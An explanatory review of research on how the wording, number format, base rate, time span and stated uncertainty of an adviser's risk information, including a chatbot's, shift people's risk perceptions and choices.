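Even when an adviser describes only harms, the number format can make a danger look larger or smaller. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. People seem to react to the number of deaths and give too little weight to the size of the group, which psychologists call denominator neglect. However, these were ratings, and people who rate a risk higher don't always choose differently.

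In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who make such judgments at work, whether they would discharge a hypothetical patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one.

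This is probably because readers picture twenty violent people when they see "20 of every 100", but one man who will probably harm nobody when they see "a 20% chance". If so, using a percentage may matter less than whether the sentence is about a group or an individual, and the experiment changed both at once.

In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that people found a medical risk larger and more worrying when it was written as "1 in X", such as "1 in 12", than when it was written with a larger numerator, such as "10 in 120". Denominator neglect would predict the opposite, because ten cases sound like more than one. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues ran five replications in 2014, and three found no significant effect. Pooling these with the original studies gave 11 comparisons, 1,131 participants and an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than Pighin's team had estimated. The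 effect is probably real, but a single study of ordinary size can easily miss it.

Larger numbers therefore don't always frighten people more. The format can also change the effect of gain and loss wording. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which framing affected risk preferences differently when the outcomes were percentages of lives instead of numbers of lives. All these formats state the absolute risk, unlike "doubles your risk", which leaves out the base rate. But a chatbot that habitually writes "a 20% chance" may make a harm seem less serious than one that writes "20 in 100", even if its developer never thought about the format.

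### What readers may reasonably infer

The claim that wording changed people's attitude to risk assumes that both groups in the disease problem understood the same facts, which David Mandel disputed in 2014. People often use a number as a minimum, as when someone with three spare chairs truthfully says they have two. If people read the disease problem this way, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die.

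Someone who reads the sentences this way might expect Program A to save 250 people under the first wording and 150 under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average. A person with no aversion to risk would then take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second, as most of the students did. The wording would have changed their beliefs about the outcomes but not their attitude to risk.

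McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this explanation accounts for the whole effect, because similar reversals occur with gambles for money. If an experimenter offers you a sure $500, you are unlikely to think you might get $600. The explanation still weakens the disease problem as evidence about people's attitudes to risk, and most of the large replications used that problem.

A second objection is that the speaker's choice of wording may itself give listeners relevant information. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call this "leakage", and count two descriptions as information equivalent only if the choice between them leaks nothing relevant. Their experiments show that leakage happens even in trivial situations.

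Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. In one experiment described by Sher and McKenzie, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. The die had either one black side and five white sides or the reverse. When it came up black three times, 83% of those with one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with five. Listeners rely on this habit when they interpret a description. When the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup", people more often set out the cup that had started full.

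When a doctor describes a single treatment with "15% die", a cautious response can be sensible, because a doctor who puts it that way may well know that other treatments do better. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) extend this view to framing in general, arguing that people respond sensibly to differently framed messages because those messages communicate different information.

It is harder to apply to a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie asked people which program they preferred in the disease problem, then had them describe both programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a listener initially thinks both preferences are equally likely, hearing "saved" should raise the probability that the speaker favors the sure option to about 63% (0.81 /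 (0.81 + 0.48)). Hearing "die" should lower it to about 27% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52)).

But speakers in both groups usually described the gamble as a chance that 600 would be saved and a chance that 600 would die. In the standard problem, both programs are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Nobody has established that mixing the two wordings hints at one program over the other, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

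McKenzie and colleagues offer another defense of people who switch. A person may have no settled preference between 200 certain survivors and a one-third chance of 600, just as someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. If neither option is better by that person's own values, choosing one today and the other tomorrow isn't a mistake. Participants who changed their answer between the two versions rated doing so as somewhat reasonable, and arguments for and against consistency hardly changed their view.

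This means the client isn't being irrational, but it doesn't reduce the adviser's influence, because wording is most likely to determine the decision when a client has no settled preference.

### When the adviser has an interest in the choice

Ordinary people can choose wording that steers others toward an option. When Sher and McKenzie told participants to persuade someone to take the sure option, the participants were more likely to describe both programs in terms of lives saved than when they were promoting the gamble. A listener who infers from this wording that the speaker favors the sure option would be right. That inference is useful if the speaker is a doctor who wants the patient to do well, but from a broker paid for each trade, the listener learns only which option is good for the broker.

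Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested whether people choose and interpret wording differently when the speaker benefits from misleading the listener. They paired 146 students. One student in each pair, the messenger, chose how to word a proportion, and the other guessed the reference point behind it. In the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was correct. Messengers chose wordings that revealed the reference point, and guessers picked up on them. In the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. Messengers stopped basing their wording on the reference point, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings.

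The students knew exactly when their partner's interests began to conflict with theirs, and they got feedback after each round. People using a chatbot rarely have either advantage. Knowing about a conflict of interest may not be enough to protect them. In Greubel and colleagues' index fund experiment, disclosing the bank's stake didn't weaken the chatbot's influence, although people may have been following its arguments rather than its phrasing.

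Noticing the wording doesn't reliably protect people either. Holmes and colleagues studied sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Among people who didn't mention such sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% thought boys were naturally better at math when boys were the standard, compared with 35% when girls were. The gap was smaller among those who did mention them, at 51% and 29%, but recognizing the influence weakened the effect only when the sentence invoked a stereotype that people had reason to reject. A client who notices that an AI adviser keeps talking about gains, but doesn't know that its operator earns a fee on trades, has no comparable reason to discount that wording.

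### How the advice itself is phrased

An adviser usually recommends a choice as well as describing the odds, and can phrase the recommendation as a gain to pursue or a loss to avoid. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) reports two experiments in which students repeatedly chose between two cards, one of which was correct. Before each choice, an adviser who was right 60% of the time told them either that one card would bring a reward or that the other would bring a loss. Both messages recommended the same card. In the first experiment, 38 students followed the positive advice 78% of the time and the negative advice 70% of the time.

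The second experiment separated games in which students could only win money from games in which they could only lose it. The abstract lists 74 participants, but the methods section and the statistics fit 39. In the winning game, students followed positive advice about 14 percentage points more often than negative advice. In the losing game, the difference was less than one point. Negative advice had slightly more weight in the losing game in a mathematical model of the students' learning. The paper treats this as evidence that negative phrasing works better when people face losses, but the students' choices don't show that effect.

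Neither card was safer than the other, so these experiments measure how much people rely on advice, not how much risk they accept. Negative advice names the card to avoid, so using it takes an extra step, and students had six seconds to respond. Some may have followed it less often because it was harder to process. Still, when an adviser recommends a risky investment, phrasing that makes people follow recommendations more often will lead more of them to take the risk, whatever they believe about the odds.

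## How does the choice of base rate or time span change how risky an option looks?

"2 in 10,000" and "0.02%" express the same risk. Before giving the figure in either format, an adviser has to decide whose risk to count, what to compare it with and how long a period to cover. A client who asks "How risky is this?" rarely specifies any of these, so the adviser has to choose them.

Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An adviser could truthfully write any of these sentences:

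- The drug doubles the risk of a clot.
- It causes one extra clot a year for every 10,000 people who take it.
- Over ten years, it causes about one extra clot for every 1,000 people who take it.
- In any year, 99.98% of people who take it have no clot, compared with 99.99% of people who don't.

"Doubles" describes relative risk, which is the new risk divided by the old one. "One extra clot for every 10,000 people" describes the change in absolute risk, which is the new risk minus the old one. A rise from 10% to 20% is also a doubling, but it would mean one extra clot for every ten people. Someone who reads only "doubles" therefore can't tell how much danger the drug adds, so the sentence presents the risk selectively. The absolute change is also incomplete, because one extra clot for every 10,000 people could mean a rise from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 501. Readers need the old risk, the new risk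 and the period they cover to work out both the relative and absolute changes over that time.

The base rate, here 1 in 10,000, depends on which group it describes. Suppose it is an average over all adults, and that the rate for smokers over 40 is 10 in 10,000. If the drug doubles their risk too, it causes ten extra clots a year for every 10,000 of them. An adviser who tells a 45-year-old smoker about "one extra clot for every 10,000 adults" is quoting a correct figure, but the smoker's added risk is ten times higher.

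No single group is right, because everybody belongs to many. The smoker may also be a keen runner with no family history of clots. A narrower group resembles the client more closely but contains fewer people, so its rate is less reliable. Among 2,000 people with a true yearly risk of 10 in 10,000, you would expect two clots in a year, but there is about a 14% chance of none and about the same chance of four or more. An adviser who wants to encourage or discourage a client can often find a defensible group with a rate that suits that aim.

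### Relative and absolute risk

In a study published in 1993, researchers asked 470 patients waiting at an American outpatient clinic to choose between two drugs for a hypothetical serious disease. The drugs worked equally well, but the questionnaire described one drug's benefit in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. Of the patients, 56.8% chose the drug described in relative terms, 14.7% chose the other, and 15.5% said they had no preference. The pattern held across a wide range of ages and levels of education.

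Further questions suggested that this was because the patients ignored how common the disease was and reasoned as if everybody would get it. Someone who makes this mistake takes "halves the risk" to mean that half of all patients would be saved. The relative figure would then affect choices by changing patients' beliefs about the odds, without changing their attitude to risk.

I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, quotes a researcher, Dr. Sheridan, on how people decide whether to take a drug, as opposed to choosing between two. Sheridan reports having repeatedly found that people are more likely to choose to take a medication when they see its benefit as a relative reduction. The article gives the example of a drug that lowers a risk from eight in 100 to four in 100, which is a relative reduction of 50%, or an absolute reduction of four percentage points.

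Relative figures can also make an option less appealing. In a telephone survey of 952 adults in Michigan, 66.8% said they would recommend that a female friend take a drug to prevent a bone disease. Fewer said so after hearing that the drug raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was larger when they heard the increase in relative terms.

*Presenting Risk Information*, a review of how doctors and researchers describe risks to patients, found that the choice between relative and absolute figures had the largest effects of any change in presentation it examined. But the evidence was limited, since only three kinds of change were tested in three or more studies.

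An adviser can describe a drug's benefit as a relative risk and its harm as an absolute risk, or the reverse. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. For every 1,000 people who take it, one fewer has a heart attack and one more has a serious bleed. The adviser could write that the drug "halves the risk of a heart attack and causes one extra serious bleed per 1,000 people", or that it "doubles the risk of serious bleeding and prevents one heart attack per 1,000 people". Both sentences are accurate, but most readers would probably be more willing to take the drug after reading the first. A rule requiring absolute risks throughout would remove this particular choice.

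Relative figures are useful to people who know their own base rate. If a drug doubles the risk of a clot in most groups, they can double their base rate and get a better estimate than the average absolute figure would give them. The patients who treated the base rate as one did not make this calculation.

With investments, the starting level often depends on the date chosen. A fund that falls from £100 to £50 and then recovers to £80 is "up 60% from its low" and "down 20% from its peak". An adviser who picks either date also sets the reference point from which the client sees a gain or a loss.

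### One year or six

Imagine a share index that rises 30% with probability 0.7 and falls 10% with probability 0.3 each year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of losing money in one year is 30%. If a client invests £100 and leaves it alone for six years, the result depends only on how many of those years are bad. With k bad years, the £100 becomes

£100 × 1.3^(6−k) × 0.9^k

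and the probability of exactly k bad years is the number of ways to choose them, multiplied by 0.3^k × 0.7^(6−k).

| Bad years out of six | Probability | £100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | £483 |
| 1 | 30.3% | £334 |
| 2 | 32.4% | £231 |
| 3 | 18.5% | £160 |
| 4 | 6.0% | £111 |
| 5 | 1.0% | £77 |
| 6 | 0.07% | £53 |

The client loses money over the six years only if at least five of them are bad, so the chance of a loss is 1.02% + 0.07%, or about 1.1%. An adviser can truthfully give the chance of a loss as 30% for a single year or 1.1% for all six. It could also say that the client has an 88% chance of at least one losing year, since 1 − 0.7^6 is about 0.88.

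The six-year figure is relevant only to a client who can leave the money alone for six years. It also relies on the years being independent. If bad years tend to follow one another, as they might in a long recession, the true chance of a loss is higher. The largest possible loss also grows, from £10 over one year to £47 over six, even though the chance of a loss shrinks.

Whether the longer period makes the index a better bet depends on the client's utility function. For someone with square-root utility and no other money, £100 in the index for one year is worth as much as a guaranteed £117.23. Each further year multiplies that guaranteed amount by 1.1723, so the sixth year is as attractive as the first. This client would be wrong to find the index more appealing because the chance of a loss over the longer period is only 1.1%.

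Many people would still find it more appealing. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business graduate students valued simple gambles that they would play once, five times or fifty times. They recognized that the spread of total outcomes grows with the number of plays, but their ratings of risk had little to do with that spread. The ratings followed the chance of ending with a loss, which the students overestimated. An adviser who gives them the correct six-year chance of a loss corrects that error, but also gives them the one statistic they treat as the whole of the risk and leaves out how large a loss could be.

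### Why combining gambles can make them attractive

In 1995, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler attributed this pattern to what they called myopic loss aversion. Someone who judges each gamble separately sees many more losses than someone who judges only the total, and loss aversion makes those losses count more than gains of the same size.

A bet that Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters used in 1997 shows how this works. Each dollar staked has a one-third chance of winning $2.50 and a two-thirds chance of being lost. Suppose a person feels losses 1.5 times as strongly as gains. A single bet is worth

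⅓ × 2.50 − 1.5 × ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17

so they refuse it. Over three bets, they could lose $3 (probability 8/27) or win $0.50 (12/27), $4 (6/27) or $7.50 (1/27). Judged as a package, the three bets are worth

12/27 × 0.50 + 6/27 × 4 + 1/27 × 7.50 − 1.5 × 8/27 × 3 ≈ +0.06

and the same person accepts. Their feelings about gains and losses haven't changed, and neither have the odds of any bet.

*Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1999) tested the idea by changing only the description of a series of bets. Many people who had turned down the series accepted it once they saw the chance of each possible total gain or loss. The two descriptions are equivalent, because the odds of one bet and the number of bets determine the chance of each total. The result fits myopic loss aversion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people had overestimated the chance of losing money overall and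 corrected their beliefs when they saw the actual chances.

Benartzi and Thaler then applied this to retirement savings. Some workers saw a chart of past one-year returns on stocks and bonds, while others saw simulated thirty-year returns. Those who saw the long-term chart put 19 to 41 percentage points more of their savings into stocks. An effect that large would make the choice of time span one of the strongest influences an adviser has on how much risk people take.

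Feedback after an investment also seemed to affect how much risk people took. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), people learned from experience about the investments they were choosing between. Those who saw their results most often took the least risk and earned the least money. Seeing results yearly instead of monthly raised the share people put into stocks by 28.7 percentage points.

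### What happened with real funds

*Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2017) examined whether a financial firm could raise its clients' risk-taking in these ways. The researchers gave each of 597 American adults $325 to divide among four real index funds, which held US stocks, international stocks, bonds and money-market investments. Participants could change their portfolio at any time over the next year, after which they received whatever it was worth.

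One group saw charts of one-year returns from 1971 to 2007, and another saw charts of five-year returns, expressed as a yearly rate. A third group saw no charts. The researchers also paid half the participants to check their results every week and the other half every six months.

Participants who saw the five-year charts put 2 percentage points less of their money into stocks than those who saw the one-year charts, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 5.7 points less to 1.6 points more). Expecting to check results every six months instead of every week made practically no difference to how much people invested in stocks at the start. Neither change had a clear effect even among the 47% of participants who had refused an equal chance of winning $8 or losing $5, the group that should have been most prone to myopic loss aversion.

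Within that total, the five-year charts raised investment in US stocks by 4.2 points, as Benartzi and Thaler would have predicted, but lowered investment in international stocks by 6.2 points. Beshears and colleagues attribute this to averaging over five years, which removed the exceptionally good years that had made international stocks stand out. In the one-year chart, the tallest bar for international stocks was twice as high as the tallest for US stocks. In the five-year chart it was only 1.2 times as high, and international stocks did worse than US stocks through much of the rest of the chart.

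This result doesn't refute the finding on thirty-year charts, because comparing one year with five is a weaker contrast than comparing one year with thirty. The researchers chose five years because ordinary investors find simulated returns hard to understand, which would make a firm less likely to use them. The experiment does show that a longer period can make one risky asset look better and another look worse, so an adviser can't count on longer periods to make clients take more risk in general.

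Seeing a chart affected participants' choices more than the period it covered did. Those who saw either chart put 9 to 11 points more into stocks than those who saw none, probably because some hadn't known how well stocks had done in the past. Whether an AI adviser mentions historical returns may therefore matter more than whether it reports them by the year or by the decade.

### When the effect of frequent results disappears

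The same team ran a second experiment in 2013 to find out why the frequency of feedback hadn't mattered. They went back to Gneezy and Potters's bet and changed one feature at a time. Some participants set their stake before each round and saw the result after it, while others set their stake for three rounds at once and saw the three results together.

With the original bet, people who saw their results three at a time staked 15.8 percentage points more of their money across two waves of participants, though the effect was clear only in the second wave. The effect disappeared when the researchers shrank the returns to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, much closer to what a stock fund might do in a year, and gave people ten times as much to invest so that the sums at risk stayed the same. It also did not appear when the returns came from the actual history of the US stock market, or when participants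 used the original bet but had to wait weeks for their results.

Loss aversion alone doesn't explain this. Someone who dislikes losing $2 on a bet that pays 250% should dislike it just as much on one that pays 25%, and combining three rounds should help about equally in both cases. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the original bet is unusually easy to think about in threes. A person can expect one win and two losses, so betting $1 in each round returns $3.50 on the $3 bet. With the smaller returns, the sum is 2 × $0.90 + $1.25, which few people do in their heads. This explanation fits the results, but the team arrived at it afterward and didn't test it separately.

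Each version of the bet had only about 80 participants per wave, and the estimates for the more realistic versions changed sign between the two waves. The study could have missed small effects, but probably not effects as large as those in the early experiments.

A chatbot's client may read one answer about one fund and decide within minutes, as people do in a laboratory. But the fund will have ordinary returns, and the results will arrive over months or years, as they did when Beshears and colleagues found no effect. The experiments that showed large effects are therefore a poor guide to how much an adviser could change clients' investments by reporting results less often.

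### Watching outcomes instead of reading about them

An adviser can also show clients possible outcomes one at a time. A program repeatedly draws a return at random from the fund's expected returns and shows it, so the client gets a sense of how often losses occur. Researchers call this experience sampling, or simulated experience.

In 2013 Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley compared ways of showing people the risk of a fund. Participants learned about a risky fund from numbers, random draws, a graph or a tool that combined all three, then divided money between that fund and a risk-free one. Those who saw the draws, alone or in the combined tool, put more into the risky fund. They also perceived less risk, were more confident about the fund and estimated a lower chance of loss.

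Participants who used the combined tool answered questions about the risky fund more accurately, and those who took more risk were no more dissatisfied with their returns, so it is hard to call the change harmful. If people who read only numbers overestimate the chance of a loss, as the business students did with repeated gambles, participants may have taken more risk because the simulation left them better informed.

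Experience may eventually have the same effect as a simulation. In later research, investors who had read only a description took several rounds of investing to put about as much into the risky asset as investors who had started with simulations. If so, an adviser's choice of format would matter most for first decisions and for decisions people make only once.

An adviser that uses simulation also chooses how many outcomes the client sees. The index described earlier has a 1.1% chance of a loss over six years, so a client who watches 20 simulated six-year outcomes has about an 80% chance of seeing no losses. With 100 outcomes, that chance falls to about 33%. Even with an accurate simulation, a client who sees no losses in 20 outcomes might conclude that losses don't happen.

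### Should clients treat missing facts as bad news?

There is an economic argument that omissions like these shouldn't matter. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more. He can conceal facts about the product but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that whatever is missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

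Suppose a fund's chance of a loss could be 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, and the client considers these equally likely. If no broker disclosed the chance, the client would assume the average, 18.75%. Brokers whose funds have a 5% or 10% chance would therefore gain by disclosing it. The client would then infer that a silent broker's fund has a 20% or 40% chance, an average of 30%, so brokers with a 20% chance would gain by disclosing it too. After that, the client would assume a 40% chance whenever a broker stayed silent, so no broker would benefit from silence.

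If real clients reasoned like this, selective presentation would do them no harm, so a ban on false statements would be enough. If a seller told them that a drug "halves your risk", they would conclude that their risk without the drug was tiny, because the seller would have stated a large one.

But the client has to notice that something is missing. The word "halves" is a clue, because nothing can be halved without a starting level. "The chance of a loss over six years is 1.1%" seems complete, and few readers would think to ask about the chance in one year or the size of the worst loss. Every figure also leaves out many other periods and comparison groups, and a client who assumed the worst about all of them would never invest.

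The argument also depends on why the adviser omits the one-year figure. A broker may be hiding it, but a chatbot may leave it out because the developer asked for short answers, in which case the omission isn't evidence about the fund.

Even in nearly ideal conditions, people aren't skeptical enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) set up a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent. These senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers didn't treat silence as the bad sign it was. The senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

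In the fund example, suppose the client keeps assuming that a silent broker's fund has an 18.75% chance of a loss. Brokers whose funds have a 20% or 40% chance can then both stay silent. The average chance of a loss among the silent funds is 30%, so the client underestimates it by more than 11 percentage points, even though no broker has said anything false.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and clients usually do not get it either. A person who chooses a pension fund or agrees to an operation based on an adviser's figures may wait years for the outcome, and may never find out which figures the adviser left out.

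## What happens when the adviser gives a range or admits doubt?

An adviser that gives an option a 75% chance of success may have evidence that fits anything from 60% to 90%. It can state the 75%, the range or both. It can also admit doubt about its own reliability, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…". Giving a range and admitting doubt can push a client's choices in opposite directions.

### Why unknown odds put people off, and when they don't

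Most people offered Ellsberg's two bags of red and black balls choose the one they know is half red and half black over the one with an unknown mix, whichever color wins the prize. If red wins, someone who cares only about the odds should choose the known bag only if they believe fewer than half the balls in the other bag are red. If they also choose the known bag when black wins, they must believe fewer than half are black. These can't both be true, so no belief about the mix explains the two choices, and people seem to be avoiding the ambiguity itself.

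One way to model this is to suppose that a person puts a weight α on the worst odds in a range and the remaining weight, 1 − α, on the best. For a chance of success between 60% and 90%, someone with α = 0.7 acts as if the chance were

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

With square-root utility, a gamble that pays £200 on success is then worth £95.22 to them, about £17 less than the £112.50 it would be worth if the adviser had said 75%. For someone with α = 0.3, who leans toward the best case, the same range acts like an 81% chance and raises the value to £131.22.

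The direction also depends on the kind of bet. When Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann introduced losses or low likelihoods, the usual dislike of ambiguity disappeared or turned into a preference for it. A bet on one color from a bag of balls in ten colors illustrates why low likelihoods might do this. Your color has a 10% chance if the bag holds ten balls of each. If nobody knows the mix, the chance could be much higher than 10% but can't be much lower.

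If this carries over to advice, a range could discourage a client from making a fairly safe investment and encourage a seriously ill patient to try a treatment that is unlikely to work. With "between 0% and 10%", the patient can hope for better odds than with "5%". But bets on colored balls are very different from either decision, so this is only a prediction.

### What a range does to trust

A client may also take a range as a sign that the adviser doesn't know much. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using news-style texts about unemployment, tigers and global warming. In the unemployment text, some readers saw only an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty"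 and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the three topics, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The range may have been reassuring by comparison, because it puts the true figure within about 5% of the estimate. Someone told only "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell that the uncertainty is so small.

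Readers noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in a second experiment, readers did not rate the number as significantly more or less certain. Few people know whether a margin of 71,000 is large for an unemployment figure. Clients may therefore react to an adviser's very wide range much as they would to a narrow one, at least if they have nothing to compare it with.

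*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same pattern in a larger survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, conducted early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All the participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the people who produced it. Vague statements that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of future deaths.

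The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. People can also interpret a range in opposite ways, which an average can hide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on environmental risks in which a range suggested honesty and competence to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to between 8% and 20%.

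These studies measured trust in facts, and participants didn't have to choose between a safe option and a risky one. Still, the results weaken the excuse for leaving out a range because clients would otherwise stop believing the adviser.

A range can also mislead when it replaces the best estimate, as it could with the hospital figure. The middle of "10% to 34%" is 22%, so a reader who saw only the range might reasonably guess 22%, five percentage points above the best estimate. An adviser could go further and say only that the risk is "as low as 10%" or "as high as 34%". Both statements would be true, but they would probably lead to different decisions.

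### Two true ranges for the same option

Suppose a fund's yearly returns over 50 years averaged 7%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. An adviser could say either of the following:

- The fund's long-run average return is probably between 2% and 12% a year.
- In most years, the fund returns between −28% and 42%.

Both are 95% ranges calculated from the same data. The second shows how much individual years vary, and it extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average. The first shows how precisely 50 years of data pin down the average itself. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations:

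18 / √50 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

More data would shrink the first range, but the fund would be just as volatile. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund loses money in about 35% of years. A client who sees only "between 2% and 12%" could easily conclude that the fund almost never loses money.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested whether people make this mistake. Participants imagined competing for 250 "Ice Dollars" by sliding a boulder farther than an equally skilled opponent. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.3 meters, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

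Everyone saw a chart of the two averages with error bars, the lines that mark a range around each. For some participants, the bars showed the uncertainty about the averages, about one meter either way. For others, they showed the spread of individual slides, about 30 meters either way. A reader who knew that each average came from 1,000 slides could convert one chart into the other, since the wide bars are √1,000 times as long as the narrow ones, but hardly anyone does that in their head.

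| | Narrow bars | Wide bars | Correct or risk-neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judged chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Average amount people would pay to rent it | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The right-hand figure for the rent is what someone indifferent to risk would pay. The special boulder raises the chance of winning by seven percentage points, so that person would pay 7% of 250, or 17.5.

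Beliefs about the odds are enough to explain the difference in what people would pay. By the same arithmetic, a boulder that wins 86% of the time is worth 90 Ice Dollars and one that wins 67% of the time is worth 42.5. That gap is larger than the 30 Ice Dollar difference between the two groups' offers, so the narrow bars need not have made anyone more willing to take risks. The money was imaginary, and the answer slider started at 250, which may be partly why both groups offered so much. But the slider started at the same point for everyone, so it can't explain the difference between the groups.

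Explaining both ranges in the caption helped only a little. People with the narrow bars still offered 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for those with the wide bars. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues kept the narrow bars but drew them on an axis long enough to show the full spread of slides. The average offer fell from 88 to 70. It was 52 with wide bars and 49 with an animation of individual slides. When participants drew the results they expected from 100 slides, all the groups got the averages about right, but those who had seen narrow bars drew the individual slides too similar to one another.

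Training doesn't reliably prevent the confusion. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomized experiments in which even experts confused the precision of an average with the spread of individual outcomes. Researchers traditionally emphasize the precision of the average, so a chatbot that summarizes a medical trial may pass on that narrow range because it is the one in the paper. A patient deciding whether to take the drug usually needs the wider range of individual outcomes, because their own result may differ from the average.

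Just marking the average on a chart can cause a smaller bias. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested several kinds of uncertainty chart with and without the average in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. They found that adding it slightly biased both people's estimates and their decisions.

### When the adviser doubts its own answer

An adviser can express uncertainty by saying "There is a 30% chance that this fund will lose money" or "I'm not sure about this," but only the second gives the client a reason to disregard the adviser. Early experiments with chatbots found that people respond to such admissions of doubt.

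Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Participants in this group gave the same answer as the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in a group that saw the AI's answers without such phrases.

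Relying less on the AI helped people answer 47.8% of questions correctly when it was wrong, up from 33.0% without the phrases. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time, so admitting doubt recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers.

Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect overall, and Kim and colleagues found no significant difference from the group without them. Within the group that saw these phrases, participants agreed with 70.9% of the answers that carried one and 84.7% of those that didn't. The group that never saw any doubt agreed with 80.9%. Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between 84.7% and 80.9%, and it could be due to chance, but doubt about some answers might also make the others more convincing.

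Another experiment, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), gives this idea some support. In it, 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", and had to decide whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. Both agents used the same moderately confident phrases for 20 of their 30 replies. In the rest, one agent sounded certain and the other unsure.

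Players relied on the moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure", about five percentage points more often when they came from the usually unsure agent than when they came from the confident one. Such phrases are evidently more persuasive when an adviser's other answers sound unsure. But players also rated the unsure agent as less competent, and only 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent.

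In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that reliance also varied by subject. People relied on moderately confident replies 58.5% of the time for mathematics questions and 49.6% for law. If people think computers are good at mathematics, they may trust a chatbot's probabilities more than its other claims, whether or not the probabilities are accurate.

### Confidence and the length of an explanation

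The experiments so far assigned expressions of doubt regardless of whether the AI had reason to doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model internally assigned to them. Participants read each answer with an explanation and estimated how likely it was to be right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

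The models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of this internal information. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the answers. Participants were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, and the shortest replies, which gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, had about nine.

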